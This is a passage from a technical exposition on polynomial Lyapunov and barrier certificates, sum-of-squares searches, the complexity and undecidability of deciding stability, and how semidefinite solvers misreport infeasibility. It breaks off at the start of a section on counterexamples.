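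V(e^(α(k−1)), α) < V(k, αk) for every k > 1.

If V is a polynomial, the right side grows only polynomially in k, while the left side grows exponentially unless V(x, α) does not depend on x. That can happen for only finitely many values of α, and for any other α the inequality fails once k is large. The logarithm avoids this problem because it turns the exponential growth of x into linear growth.

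The difficulty in this example arises only far from the origin. On the strip |x| ≤ R, the quadratic V = x² + R²y² has V′ = −2x² + 2x²y − 2R²y². Since 2x²y ≤ x² + x²y² ≤ x² + R²y², this is at most −x² − R²y², so V decreases everywhere in the strip except at the origin. An engineer who needs the decrease only on a bounded region can therefore still use a polynomial.

Bounding the region does not always help. An earlier example by Bacciotti and Rosier has no polynomial Lyapunov function even close to the origin, because its trajectories decay too slowly there. That example might never arise in practice, since it depends on an irrational coefficient, which a computer working with ordinary numbers cannot represent exactly. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives a system with only rational coefficients that also has no polynomial Lyapunov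 function near the origin.

### Stable systems that need a high degree

Even when a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, its degree may be far higher than the system's degree suggests. The best-understood examples are homogeneous systems, in which the components of f are all forms of the same degree. A form, or homogeneous polynomial, is a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree.

Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, describe a family of homogeneous cubic systems in the plane for which no degree is always enough. They start from the function

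H = (2x² + y²)^λ (x² + y²), with λ > 0.

The velocity at each point is the gradient of H, rescaled to make it a cubic polynomial and rotated by 90° plus a small angle θ. When θ = 0, the state circles forever along a level curve of H. When θ is slightly positive, the state spirals slowly inwards and H proves stability, but H is not a polynomial if λ is irrational.

Suppose that, for some fixed d, every system with small θ had a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree at most d. As θ shrinks to zero, these functions, suitably rescaled, have a limit point. This limit is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d that never increases along the closed orbits of the system with θ = 0. Since each orbit returns to its starting point, the polynomial must be constant on it. But for irrational λ, only constant polynomials are constant on every level curve of H. So for every d, some stable system in the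 family has no polynomial Lyapunov function of degree d or lower.

When λ is rational, we can calculate the required degree. For example, if λ = 22/7, then H⁷ = (2x² + y²)²²(x² + y²)⁷ is a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree 58. By the same limiting argument, no polynomial of lower degree works once θ is small enough, because no lower power of H is a polynomial. If λ = 355/113, the required degree is 936, even though both systems are cubic and have only two variables.

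A second family shows that a higher degree can even be worse. Consider

x′ = −x³ sin θ + y³ cos θ, y′ = −x³ cos θ − y³ sin θ.

The quartic x⁴ + y⁴ changes at the rate −4 sin θ (x⁶ + y⁶), so it is a Lyapunov function for any θ between 0 and π. Yet Ahmadi and Parrilo found that when θ is positive but below about 0.0267, no form of degree 6 is a Lyapunov function. At θ = 0 the orbits follow the level curves of x⁴ + y⁴, and no form of degree 6 is constant on those curves. When a system is homogeneous, engineers often search only forms because this makes the program smaller. The forms of degree 6 do not include those of degree 4, so an engineer who skips degree 4 can miss a certificate. A template of all polynomials of degree up to 6 avoids this problem because it contains the quartic.

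### Hilbert's cases and the Motzkin polynomial

The second cause of failure is the gap between polynomials that are never negative and sums of squares. Hilbert's list of the cases without a gap, from 1888, allows forms one more variable than ordinary polynomials, because setting one variable of a form to 1 gives an ordinary polynomial in the others. Every nonnegative form is therefore a sum of squares if it has

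- two variables, whatever its degree,
- degree 2, whatever the number of variables,
- three variables and degree 4.

In every other combination of even degree and number of variables, some nonnegative form is not a sum of squares.

The first explicit example appeared nearly 80 years later. It is due to Motzkin:

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

M is never negative because the average of three nonnegative numbers is at least the cube root of their product. For the numbers x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1, that cube root is x²y², so their sum is at least 3x²y².

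Comparing coefficients shows that M is not a sum of squares. Suppose M = q₁² + … + qₖ². Each qᵢ has degree at most 3. The coefficient of x⁶ on the right is the sum of the squares of the x³ coefficients, and M has no x⁶ term, so no qᵢ contains x³. With x³ gone, the missing x⁴ term rules out x² in the same way, and the missing x² term then rules out x. The same steps remove y³, y² and y. Each qᵢ is left with only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy². The only product of two of these that gives x²y² is xy times xy, so the coefficient of x²y² must be a sum of squares, but in M it is −3.

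We can still prove M nonnegative with squares if we first multiply it by a positive polynomial:

(x² + y² + 1)M = (x²y − y)² + (xy² − x)² + (x²y² − 1)² + ¼(xy³ − x³y)² + ¾(xy³ + x³y − 2xy)².

The existence of polynomials like M does not show that a search for Lyapunov functions will miss any, because a stable system has many Lyapunov functions and at least one of those in the template might always pass the sum-of-squares test. To show that the search can miss them, Ahmadi and Parrilo had to find a stable system where every valid function in the template fails the test.

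### The same solver answer with two causes

Their system is

x₁′ = −x₁³x₂² + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁³ + 4x₁²x₂² − 8x₁²x₂ + 4x₁² − x₁x₂⁴ + 4x₁x₂³ − 4x₁ + 10x₂²,

x₂′ = −9x₁²x₂ + 10x₁² + 2x₁x₂³ − 8x₁x₂² − 4x₁ − x₂³ + 4x₂² − 4x₂.

V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 changes at the rate −M(x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1), where M is the Motzkin polynomial. M is never negative, so V never rises. Its rate is zero at the origin and at (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The system is not at rest at the last three points, so a trajectory that reaches one of them moves on, and V starts to fall again. LaSalle's invariance principle, a standard extension of Lyapunov's theorem, then proves global stability. But −V′ is not a sum of squares, because it is a shifted copy of M, which is not a sum of squares either.

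V is the only quadratic certificate, up to scaling. Let U = x₁² + c₂x₁x₂ + c₃x₂², with the first coefficient scaled to 1. At (0, 2), −U′ equals −80c₂, so c₂ ≤ 0. At (2, 2) it equals 288(c₃ − 1), so c₃ ≥ 1. Along the line x₂ = 1, the leading term of −U′ is −c₂x₁³, which goes to minus infinity as x₁ → −∞ unless c₂ = 0. The leading term is then (2 − 2c₃)x₁², so c₃ ≤ 1. Hence U = x₁² + x₂² = 2V. Since V has no sum-of-squares proof, the search over quadratics is infeasible.

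If the engineer raises the degree to 4, the solver finds a quartic that satisfies both sum-of-squares conditions. Its level curves are close to circles. The engineer could also keep the quadratic template and ask that −V′ multiplied by (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 1)² + 1 be a sum of squares. V passes this test by the identity for M above. The product is linear in the unknown coefficients of V, so the search is still a semidefinite program.

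Ahmadi and Parrilo's other example is a homogeneous system of degree 7 in two variables. The search is infeasible at degrees 2, 4 and 6. V and −V′ are both forms in two variables, and Hilbert proved that nonnegative forms in two variables are always sums of squares, so the sum-of-squares conditions don't exclude any valid V. The system therefore has no Lyapunov function that is a form of degree 2, 4 or 6. No other polynomial of degree up to 6 works either, because its lowest-degree part would be a nonzero form that is never negative and never rises along the motion, and the search would have found that form. The search succeeds at degree 8. The higher degree may be needed because a typical trajectory, when plotted, stretches out in eight directions, and the level curves of V have to fit around it.

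In both examples the solver reports an infeasible program. If every condition in the search falls under one of the cases on Hilbert's list, infeasibility proves that the template contains no certificate. Otherwise the template might contain one. However, the list applies to conditions on the whole space, and barrier conditions usually apply only on part of it. For those conditions, the search can miss a valid certificate even when there is only one variable, as it did in the earlier example when the starting set was described as x³ ≥ 0 instead of x ≥ 0.

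### When a higher degree must succeed

*Sum of squares certificates for stability of planar, homogeneous, and switched systems* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2018) proves that, for three classes of system, if a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, the sum-of-squares search can find one at a high enough degree. The search imposes two conditions. The condition that the function be a sum of squares is easy to meet, because if V is a Lyapunov function, so is V², which is a sum of squares. The condition on the rate of change is harder to meet, but the paper shows that raising the degree is enough in these three classes.

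Their proof for homogeneous systems uses a theorem by Scheiderer. If p and q are forms that are positive everywhere except at the origin, then pqᵏ is a sum of squares for some whole number k. Suppose V is a form and V and −V′ are both positive except at the origin. Take p = −2VV′ and q = V², and let W = V^(2k+2). Then W is a square, and

−W′ = (k + 1)(−2VV′)V^(2k),

which is a sum of squares by Scheiderer's theorem. So if a homogeneous system has a Lyapunov function that is a form, the search succeeds at some degree.

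A similar argument covers non-homogeneous systems in two variables, provided there is a polynomial V such that V and −V′ are positive away from the origin and the highest-degree part of V is zero only at the origin. Ahmadi and Parrilo leave the question open for non-homogeneous systems in three or more variables.

The result for switched linear systems is stronger because it doesn't assume that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists. Such a system follows x′ = Aᵢx, where the matrix Aᵢ can switch at any time to another in a finite list, as when a controller jumps between modes. The theorem assumes some minimum time between jumps. Mason and colleagues had already proved that if the system is stable under every switching pattern, a single form decreases in every mode. Ahmadi and Parrilo conclude that the system is stable exactly when the sum-of-squares search succeeds at some degree.

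For homogeneous systems that assumption is still needed. Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured in 2013 that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function, which would make the search complete for this class. The conjecture still appears to be open. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) comes closest, proving that every such system has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of two polynomials. In one family of systems, a ratio of low degree is always enough, while polynomial Lyapunov functions need arbitrarily high degree. In general, though, the degree of the ratio has no upper bound either, even when the dimension and degree of the system are fixed. Without homogeneity, a stable polynomial system may have no global Lyapunov function of this kind.

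For barrier certificates, the earlier guarantee from Putinar's theorem holds only on bounded sets. Wu and colleagues remove this restriction by adding one variable, x₀, and mapping each state x to the point (1, x)/√(1 + ‖x‖²) on a sphere, where distant states land near x₀ = 0. The sphere is bounded, so Putinar's theorem applies there. The starting set, the unsafe set and the region X must be "closed at infinity", meaning that every point at x₀ = 0 allowed by a set's extended description is a limit of mapped states from that set. The set x₁ ≥ x₂² does not meet this condition as written, because its extended inequality x₀x₁ ≥ x₂² also allows the point x₀ = 0, x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0. Adding the redundant constraint x₁ ≥ 0 excludes that point.

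Wu and colleagues tried the standard search and the new one on 20 problems with two or three variables and unbounded regions, using polynomials of degree up to 6. The standard search produced a certificate that passed an exact check on 10 problems, and the new search did so on 15. The standard search failed on nine problems, and its check ran out of time on one more. The new search solved five of the nine failures. On one of these five, the standard search failed at every degree up to 6 even though a certificate of degree 3 existed, so a larger template would not have helped the engineer because the template already contained a certificate.

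### Why degree bounds rarely help

A guarantee that the search succeeds at some degree is useful only if the engineer knows when to stop. The cubic family above rules out any bound on that degree based only on the number of variables and the degree of the system. A bound has to use more information, which is usually hard to get.

Peet and Papachristodoulou (2012), in *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound*, use the decay rate of trajectories to bound the degree of a Lyapunov function. If f has degree q and every trajectory from a bounded region satisfies ‖x(t)‖ ≤ K‖x(0)‖e^(−λt), then that region has a sum-of-squares Lyapunov function of degree at most 2q^(Nk−1), where N and k depend on K, λ and how fast f varies.

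The proof constructs the Lyapunov function by approximating the trajectory over a stretch of time and integrating the squared length of the approximation. It divides that time into N intervals. On each interval it applies k rounds of Picard iteration, which repeatedly integrates f along the previous approximation. Each round multiplies the degree by q, and slow decay requires a longer stretch of time and so more intervals. For a cubic system, the degree bound is 6 when Nk = 2 and 162 when Nk = 5.

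Peet and Papachristodoulou tried this on the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a standard two-variable test system. They estimated from simulations that λ is about 0.54, which gave a degree of 6. A sum-of-squares check confirmed that the function they built decreases within a distance of 0.25 from the origin, but it does not decrease everywhere within a distance of 1.

The bound is somewhat circular as a stopping rule, because an engineer who knows K and λ already knows that the system is stable. It is more useful in reverse, because if no Lyapunov function exists up to the degree that the bound gives for some K and λ, then some trajectory in the region decays more slowly than Ke^(−λt). An infeasible program does not by itself prove that no such function exists, since the sum-of-squares conditions may have excluded a valid one.

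Bounds on the power k above are also known for theorems like Scheiderer's. Ahmadi and Parrilo describe these bounds as typically exponential and of little practical use.

### What NP-hardness rules out

Results from complexity theory make it very unlikely that any method can settle every case quickly. These results use simple systems of the form x′ = −∇p(x), where p is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 4.

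Suppose the system ẋ = −∇p(x), where p is a form of degree 4, starts in the unit ball, and everything outside the ball is unsafe. Since x·∇p = 4p, ‖x‖² changes at the rate −8p(x), so the system stays in the ball exactly when p is never negative. In that case B = ‖x‖² − 1 is a barrier certificate, so a quadratic template contains a certificate for every safe system of this kind. The only difficulty is checking it, because deciding whether a quartic form is ever negative is NP-hard. Hilbert proved that every nonnegative quartic form in up to three variables is a sum of squares, so the sum-of-squares check is exact in those cases. With four or more variables, the check can fail on a valid certificate.

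Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that global stability is also NP-hard to decide, even for homogeneous cubic systems. They start from a known hard puzzle. It gives a list of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation, and asks for true or false values that make exactly one literal in every clause true. For the single clause (x₁, x₂, x₃), they would write

p = x₁²(1 − x₁)² + x₂²(1 − x₂)² + x₃²(1 − x₃)² + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)².

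The first three terms are zero only if each variable is 0 or 1, and the last is zero only if exactly one of them is 1. More clauses add more squares. So p is positive everywhere exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Adding one variable turns p into a form V of degree 4, and the system is x′ = −∇V.

If V is positive except at the origin, then V is a Lyapunov function, since it changes at the rate −‖∇V‖². If V is zero at some other point, that point is a minimum of V, so the gradient vanishes and a state that starts there stays there instead of converging to the origin. A fast test for stability would therefore give a fast way to solve the puzzle and every other problem in NP.

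It follows that unless P = NP, no sound polynomial-time method can prove every stable system stable, whether or not it uses Lyapunov functions. A sum-of-squares search of fixed degree runs in polynomial time, so we should expect it to fail on some stable systems, whatever degree we fix.

The template is again adequate, because every stable system built from the puzzle has the Lyapunov function ‖x‖², which falls at the rate 8V. V is also a sum of squares by construction, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. The hard part is determining whether V is strictly positive everywhere except at the origin.

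NP-hardness describes the worst case as the number of variables grows. It does not identify a particular hard system or show that hard systems are common. Stability near the origin is often easy to decide. If all eigenvalues of the linear approximation of f have negative real part, the origin is locally stable, and if any has positive real part, it is unstable. Computers can check these conditions in polynomial time. The difficult cases are those where the largest real part is exactly zero, which include every homogeneous system of degree 3 or more.

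### Arnold's question

NP-hardness limits fast methods, but in 1976 Arnold asked whether any algorithm, however slow, can decide if a resting point of a polynomial system with rational coefficients is stable. He later conjectured that none exists once the degree and the number of variables are high enough. In 2013 Ahmadi and Parrilo called this the most interesting of the open complexity problems. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) had raised the same question for the cubic case. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 answer both questions.

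The first concerns Lyapunov stability, a weaker kind of stability in which trajectories that start close enough to the origin stay close but need not converge to it. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a system has this property, even among homogeneous systems of a certain fixed dimension and odd degree. Korda obtained the proof with AI systems, and it has been verified in the proof checker Lean.

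The proof turns a computer program into a differential equation. It starts with a simple machine for which no algorithm can decide, given an input n, whether the machine halts. For each n, Korda constructs a homogeneous system that is stable exactly when the machine halts on n. The system simulates the machine for one step, then restarts it and runs it for two steps, then three, and so on. Each restart pushes the state further from the origin by some factor. If the machine halts after T steps, only a limited number of restarts can occur from any initial state, so the total growth is bounded, which is equivalent to stability for a homogeneous system. If the machine never halts, the restarts never end, and some trajectory grows without limit. Korda counts restarts rather than steps because a trajectory may begin in a state that encodes nonsense, and a restart clears it.

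A month later, *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proved the result for convergence to the origin, also with a Lean proof. It holds for every odd degree from 3 up, given enough variables. Stability is decidable for the remaining degrees, since homogeneous systems of even degree are never asymptotically stable and those of degree 1 are linear. The lowest dimension in which Korda proves undecidability is five. For homogeneous systems, stability is decidable in dimension two, and dimensions three and four are open.

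These theorems also answer, at least for ratios of polynomials, a question about degree bounds that Ahmadi and Parrilo had left open. Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that a homogeneous system is stable exactly when it has a Lyapunov function of a particular rational form at some degree. Quantifier elimination can decide whether such a function exists at any given degree, so trying the degrees in order will eventually find one if the system is stable. If an algorithm could also compute from the system's coefficients a degree beyond which the search is pointless, it would decide stability, which is impossible. So any computable stopping rule will, for some stable system, end the search before it reaches a certificate of this kind.

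No matching search works for every unstable system. If every unstable homogeneous system had a finite proof of instability that a computer could check, we could search for proofs of stability and instability in parallel, and one search would always end. Some unstable systems must therefore lack such a proof, and for them both searches run forever.

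## Whether the solver's report of infeasibility can be trusted

A semidefinite solver can report that a solvable program is infeasible, a possibility we have ignored so far. It can also return a "solution" to a program that has none. Both errors can occur because these solvers use floating-point arithmetic, usually with about 16 significant digits. Certificate searches are prone to both, so an engineer should check either answer in exact arithmetic where possible.

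### What the solver computes

A sum-of-squares search asks for a positive semidefinite matrix X that satisfies linear equations A₁•X = b₁, …, Aₘ•X = bₘ, where A•X multiplies corresponding entries of the two matrices and adds the results. A dual solution consists of numbers y₁, …, yₘ such that

- S = y₁A₁ + … + yₘAₘ is positive semidefinite,
- b₁y₁ + … + bₘyₘ = −1.

*How to generate weakly infeasible semidefinite programs via Lasserre's relaxations* (Waki, 2011) gives a short proof. If some X solved the equations, S•X would equal −1, but S•X is at least zero whenever both matrices are positive semidefinite.

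An interior-point solver reports infeasibility when it finds numbers that approximately satisfy these two conditions. Suppose the second holds exactly, but the smallest eigenvalue of S is −η instead of zero. Then S•X is at least −η times the trace of X (the sum of its diagonal entries), so any solution X must have a trace of at least 1/η. An approximate dual solution therefore rules out only solutions with a smaller trace. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) gives 10⁻⁸ as the usual accuracy of solvers, though this accuracy is not guaranteed for sum-of-squares problems. At that accuracy, an infeasibility report cannot rule out solutions with a trace above 10⁸.

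Whether a certificate needs such large numbers can depend on the units. Suppose the first section's example, x′ = −x, instead had the starting set [−10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵] and the unsafe set [1.5 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵]. If B must be at least 0.5 on the unsafe set, the coefficient of x² has to be at least 4 × 10⁹. The function B = 4 × 10⁹x² − 0.4 is a valid certificate, but a solver with an accuracy of 10⁻⁸ may report that none exists. Measuring x in units of 10⁻⁵ turns this into the original example, whose coefficients are small.

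### Weak infeasibility

An infeasible semidefinite program is strongly infeasible if it has an exact dual solution. Otherwise it is weakly infeasible, meaning no matrix satisfies the constraints but some matrices come arbitrarily close. Linear programs cannot be weakly infeasible, because Farkas' lemma guarantees an exact proof of infeasibility for every infeasible one.

*An echelon form of weakly infeasible semidefinite programs* (Pataki and Touzov, 2021) illustrates weak infeasibility with a 2-by-2 matrix. Up to the order of its rows, it is the matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is free. It is never positive semidefinite, because its determinant is −1. But if we replace the 0 with 1/x, the determinant becomes zero and the matrix is positive semidefinite for every x > 0. With x = 10⁸, an error of 10⁻⁸ in that one entry therefore makes the matrix positive semidefinite.

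This program also has no dual solution. Its equations are X₂₂ = 0 and 2X₁₂ = 2, so S has rows (0, y₂) and (y₂, y₁). S is positive semidefinite only if y₂ = 0, but the other condition requires 2y₂ = −1. With y₂ = −1/2 and y₁ = 2.5 × 10⁷, the smallest eigenvalue of S is about −10⁻⁸. At that accuracy, the program has both an approximate solution and an approximate proof that no solution exists, and a solver could return either. Changing the 0 in X₂₂ = 0 to a tiny positive number makes the program feasible, and changing it to a tiny negative number makes it strongly infeasible.

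The matrix Q from the first section also arises in a search for a barrier certificate. Suppose x′ = −x starts at x = 1, and the only unsafe state is x = −1. The system is safe because x shrinks towards zero without changing sign. Let the template be B = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x², and require B(1) ≤ 0 and B(−1) ≥ 4. Subtracting gives −2c₁ ≥ 4, so c₁ ≤ −2. But the rate-of-change condition again gives Q, with rows (0, c₁/2) and (c₁/2, 2c₂), which forces c₁ = 0.

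The search is therefore infeasible, but only weakly. The function

B = 10⁸x² − 2x + 2 − 10⁸

is 0 at the start and 4 at the unsafe state. It rises only when x is between 0 and 10⁻⁸, at a rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, so a solver may accept it as a certificate. A true certificate exists at degree 4. The function 3x⁴ − 8x³ + 6x² − 1 is 0 at the start and 16 at the unsafe state, and it changes at the rate −12x²(x − 1)², which is never positive.

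### Why certificate searches are prone to this

Q has a zero on its diagonal in this example because x = 0 is an equilibrium. More generally, suppose x* is an equilibrium in X, and the solver searches for a Q such that −∇B·f − λ_X g_X = ZᵀQZ. At x*, the first term is zero and λ_X g_X is at least zero, so the expression is at most zero. If Q is positive semidefinite, the expression is also at least zero, so it must be zero, which makes Q singular for every valid B. The search therefore has no strictly interior solution, meaning one in which all the matrices are positive definite, and an arbitrarily small error can push a valid Q outside the allowed set.

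Missing monomials have the same effect. For example, the Motzkin polynomial M has no x⁶ term, so the diagonal entry of Q for x³ must be zero, which forces the rest of that row to be zero. *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (2009) shows that proofs of polynomial inequalities generally lead to degenerate semidefinite programs of this kind.

Pataki and Touzov show that the search for a constant λ that makes M − λ a sum of squares is weakly infeasible. We can check directly that a small change to M is enough to make it succeed. For any δ > 0,

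M + δ(x⁴ + y⁴) + 1/(2δ) − 1 = x²y² + (xy² − x)² + (x²y − y)² + δ(x² − 1/(2δ))² + δ(y² − 1/(2δ))².

If a solver allows an error of δ = 10⁻⁸ in the coefficients of x⁴ and y⁴, it can "solve" the program with λ of about −5 × 10⁷. If the engineer fixes λ in advance, the program becomes strongly infeasible.

### Solvers that return answers to infeasible programs

*Strange behaviors of interior-point methods for solving semidefinite programming problems* (Waki, Nakata and Muramatsu, 2012) describes such errors on a one-variable polynomial problem. A sum-of-squares relaxation gives a lower bound on a polynomial's minimum. In this problem, the best bound it could give was well below the true minimum, but standard solvers reported bounds that converged to the true minimum.

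Waki's earlier paper has an example in which every relaxation is infeasible. The problem is to minimize −x − y subject to x ≥ 0.5, y ≥ 0.5 and xy ≤ 0.5. The minimum is −1.5. The relaxation looks for the largest ρ such that

−x − y − ρ = σ₀ + σ₁(x − 0.5) + σ₂(y − 0.5) + σ₃(0.5 − xy),

where the σ's are sums of squares. To see that no ρ works, order monomials by their power of x and then by their power of y, and consider the leading term of each part. The leading term of a sum of squares has even exponents and a positive coefficient. On the right-hand side, a leading term can therefore have a negative coefficient only if both exponents are odd, which happens only in the last part. Leading terms from different parts differ in which exponents are odd, so they cannot cancel. But the leading term on the left is −x, which has a negative coefficient and exponents 1 and 0.

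The solver SeDuMi still returned −1.5, to within 10⁻⁷, at every even degree from 6 to 20. Half of these runs ended without a warning. A second solver, SDPA, also returned values close to −1.5 for most of these degrees. With slower, more stable settings, SDPA reported infeasibility at degree 10 and above, but at degree 6 it reported an optimal value of −1.527.

These answers are close to the true minimum even though the proofs behind them don't exist. Muramatsu and Waki partly explain why in *A Perturbation Theorem on Polynomial Optimization and Its Extensions*. They prove that on a compact set, a suitable small perturbation of the problem brings the relaxation's value close to the true minimum once the degree is high enough. Rounding errors may act as such a perturbation. The engineer searching for a barrier certificate could likewise receive an invalid B for a safe system.

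Pataki and Touzov tested solvers on 80 programs they built to be weakly infeasible. The commercial solver MOSEK recognized none of them as infeasible. SDPA-GMP, which can calculate to a precision of 10⁻²⁰⁰, recognized 22, including all 20 of the smallest, which used 3-by-3 matrices. Even extreme precision, then, isn't always enough. But the programs were meant to be difficult, so these results don't show how often solvers fail in ordinary use.

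### Facial reduction and other remedies

Facial reduction removes the parts of the matrix that the constraints force to zero. If a combination of the equations implies that some diagonal entries are zero, possibly after a change of coordinates, then the corresponding rows and columns of any positive semidefinite solution are also zero. The algorithm deletes them and repeats on the smaller matrix. In the 2-by-2 example, the equation X₂₂ = 0 forces the second row and column to be zero, but one of their entries must equal 1, so the problem is infeasible. In *Exact duals and short certificates of infeasibility and weak infeasibility*, Liu and Pataki (2015) prove that every infeasible semidefinite program has an exact proof of this kind, even if it has no ordinary dual solution.

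Finding the facial reduction steps can be as hard as the original problem, because each one may require an exact solution to another semidefinite program. Software therefore looks for easy cases. The zero pattern was visible in half of Pataki and Touzov's 80 programs, and the facial reduction software Sieve-SDP quickly proved all 40 infeasible. It failed on all of the other 40, which were the same programs after a change of coordinates and some row operations.

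An engineer who knows the equilibria can often do the reduction before calling the solver. For x′ = −x, every valid Q has a zero first row, so we can drop the constant from Z = (1, x) and set c₁ = 0. For the quadratic template, Q is then the single number 2c₂, which can be strictly positive.

Another remedy is to add a bound that every reasonable solution should satisfy. If the engineer requires the trace of X to be at most R, the allowed matrices form a compact set, so every infeasible program becomes strongly infeasible. An approximate dual solution with error η then proves infeasibility whenever R is less than 1/η. This rules out only certificates within the bound, but a numerical solver is unlikely to find any outside it.

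Bounding the states can help too. In Waki's problem, every allowed point also satisfies x² + y² ≤ 2. Adding this redundant constraint makes the relaxation feasible even at degree 2, because

−x − y + 2.5 = (x − 0.5)² + (y − 0.5)² + (2 − x² − y²).

Rescaling helps with badly sized coefficients. In *A Barrier Certificate Approach to the Verification of the Safe Operation*, a 2008 study of a chemical reactor, Shah, Völker and colleagues moved the operating point to the origin and scaled the concentrations from a range reaching about 14 mol/l to one roughly between −1 and 1. If these steps are not enough, the engineer can try a multiple-precision solver such as SDPA-GMP, which Waki and colleagues found handled their one-variable problem correctly.

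### Checking the answer exactly

The most reliable way to check a report of infeasibility is to round the solver's dual solution to fractions and test it in exact arithmetic. Guo, Kaltofen and Zhi (2012) use this method in *Certificates of Impossibility of Hilbert-Artin Representations of a Given Degree* to prove that certain polynomials have no sum-of-squares representation of a given form.

The Motzkin polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 gives an example small enough to check by hand. Assign these pseudo-moments to the monomials, and zero to any monomial with an odd exponent:

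| Monomials | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| x², y² | 3 |
| x²y² | 1 |
| x⁴, y⁴ | 20 |
| x⁴y², x²y⁴ | 1/2 |
| x⁶, y⁶ | 400 |

The value of M is then 1/2 + 1/2 − 3 + 1 = −1. If the square of every polynomial of degree up to 3 has a value of at least zero, M cannot be a sum of squares.

To test this, we form the matrix of values of products of two monomials, each of degree at most 3. It splits into four blocks because a product with an odd exponent has value zero. The block for 1, x² and y² has rows (1, 3, 3), (3, 20, 1) and (3, 1, 20), and its leading determinants are 1, 11 and 57. The block for x, xy² and x³ has rows (3, 1, 20), (1, 1/2, 1/2) and (20, 1/2, 400), and its leading determinants are 3, 1/2 and 77/4. The block for y, x²y and y³ is identical, and the block for xy is the number 1. All the determinants are positive, so the matrix is positive definite, which completes the proof.

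Rounding works here because the matrix is positive definite, so the proof would still be valid if a solver had returned 0.4999999 instead of 1/2. Guo and colleagues make such solutions easier to find by fixing the trace of one of the unknown matrices, which guarantees that an infeasible program has an exact dual solution. They proved, for example, that one degree-6 polynomial in four variables cannot be written as a ratio of sums of squares with a denominator of degree 2. For ill-posed polynomials, they needed a high-accuracy solver before rounding.

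A successful search needs the same kind of check. Suppose a solver returns B = x² + 10⁻⁹x − 1 for the first section's example. This is not a certificate, because B rises when x is between −5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0. Rounding the middle coefficient to zero gives the valid certificate x² − 1. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* describes a similar repair for coefficients such as 0.41667, which a continued fraction converts to 5/12. A computer algebra system then verifies the rounded result.

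That verification can also run out of time. In *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, Panja and Platzer (2025) therefore search for the barrier certificate and a proof of its validity in a single sum-of-squares program. They write the negation of the barrier conditions as polynomial equations and look for a sum of squares s such that 1 + s would have to be zero wherever all the equations hold. Since 1 + s is at least 1, the equations have no common solution. The proof includes a matrix Q, which they convert to fractions and check again to confirm that it is positive semidefinite.

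Rounding can fail when Q is singular, because a tiny change can make one of its eigenvalues negative. Some semidefinite programs have only irrational solutions, so rounding to fractions cannot give an exact one. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs*, propose a way to prove that a solution exists in such cases, using polynomial equations constructed from an approximate solution. Solving the semidefinite program exactly avoids rounding, but *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) notes that this works only for small problems. If a certificate fails an exact check, this shows only that this candidate or its proof is faulty.

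### When a non-convex search stalls

Dual solutions prove infeasibility only for convex programs, and some certificate searches are not convex. For example, Wu and colleagues' condition ∇B·f ≤ λB is bilinear when both λ and B are unknown, meaning that it is linear in either one when the other is fixed. Designing a controller u together with B also makes the problem bilinear, because for a system x′ = f(x) + g(x)u the rate of change of B contains the product of ∇B and u.

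A common approach is Prajna's method of alternating between the two sets. To see how it can fail, consider x′ = x with starting set [0, 1], unsafe set [−2, −1] and the template B = c₀ + c₁x. Let λ be a constant, and require the condition on the whole line:

c₁x ≤ λ(c₀ + c₁x) for every x.

The two sides must have the same slope, so c₁ = λc₁. If the search begins with λ = 0, then c₁ = 0 and B is constant, so the program for B is infeasible. A solver can prove this infeasibility exactly, but the proof applies only to λ = 0. With λ = 1, the same template contains a valid certificate, B = −x.

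An alternating search can also stall where progress requires changing both sets of unknowns together. Solvers that change both at once have a similar weakness. Shah and colleagues note that the penalty method in PENBMI, the solver that failed on most of Ren and Zhao's safe systems, guarantees only local convergence. For controllers, checking a given safe set is a convex problem, but Clark (2022), in *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, describes the alternating algorithm for finding one as heuristic.

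To prove that a bilinear search is infeasible, we can replace each product of unknowns with a new variable and add convex constraints that every true product satisfies. If this larger convex problem is infeasible, so is the original. Shah and colleagues tried this on their reactor, but the computation ran out of memory. Alternation and PENBMI both found certificates, PENBMI more efficiently.

The goal was to find the smallest region around the operating point that the reactor provably never leaves. The alternating search shrank the region when it found a certificate and enlarged it when it didn't, but failing to find a certificate did not prove that a smaller region was impossible. The evidence that the region could not be made much smaller came from simulation, in which trajectories under the largest allowed disturbances came close to the certified boundary.

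## Three kinds of counterexample and how to obtain a real one

A failed search for a safety certificate often produces either a dual solution or a state at which a candidate certificate violates one of its conditions. Both resemble counterexamples, but neither proves that the system is unsafe. That requires a real run from a starting state to an unsafe one, which several methods can sometimes extract from the failed search.

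### What each kind proves

Engineers use the word "counterexample" for three things:

- a real unsafe run, which is a trajectory that begins in the starting set and reaches the unsafe set,
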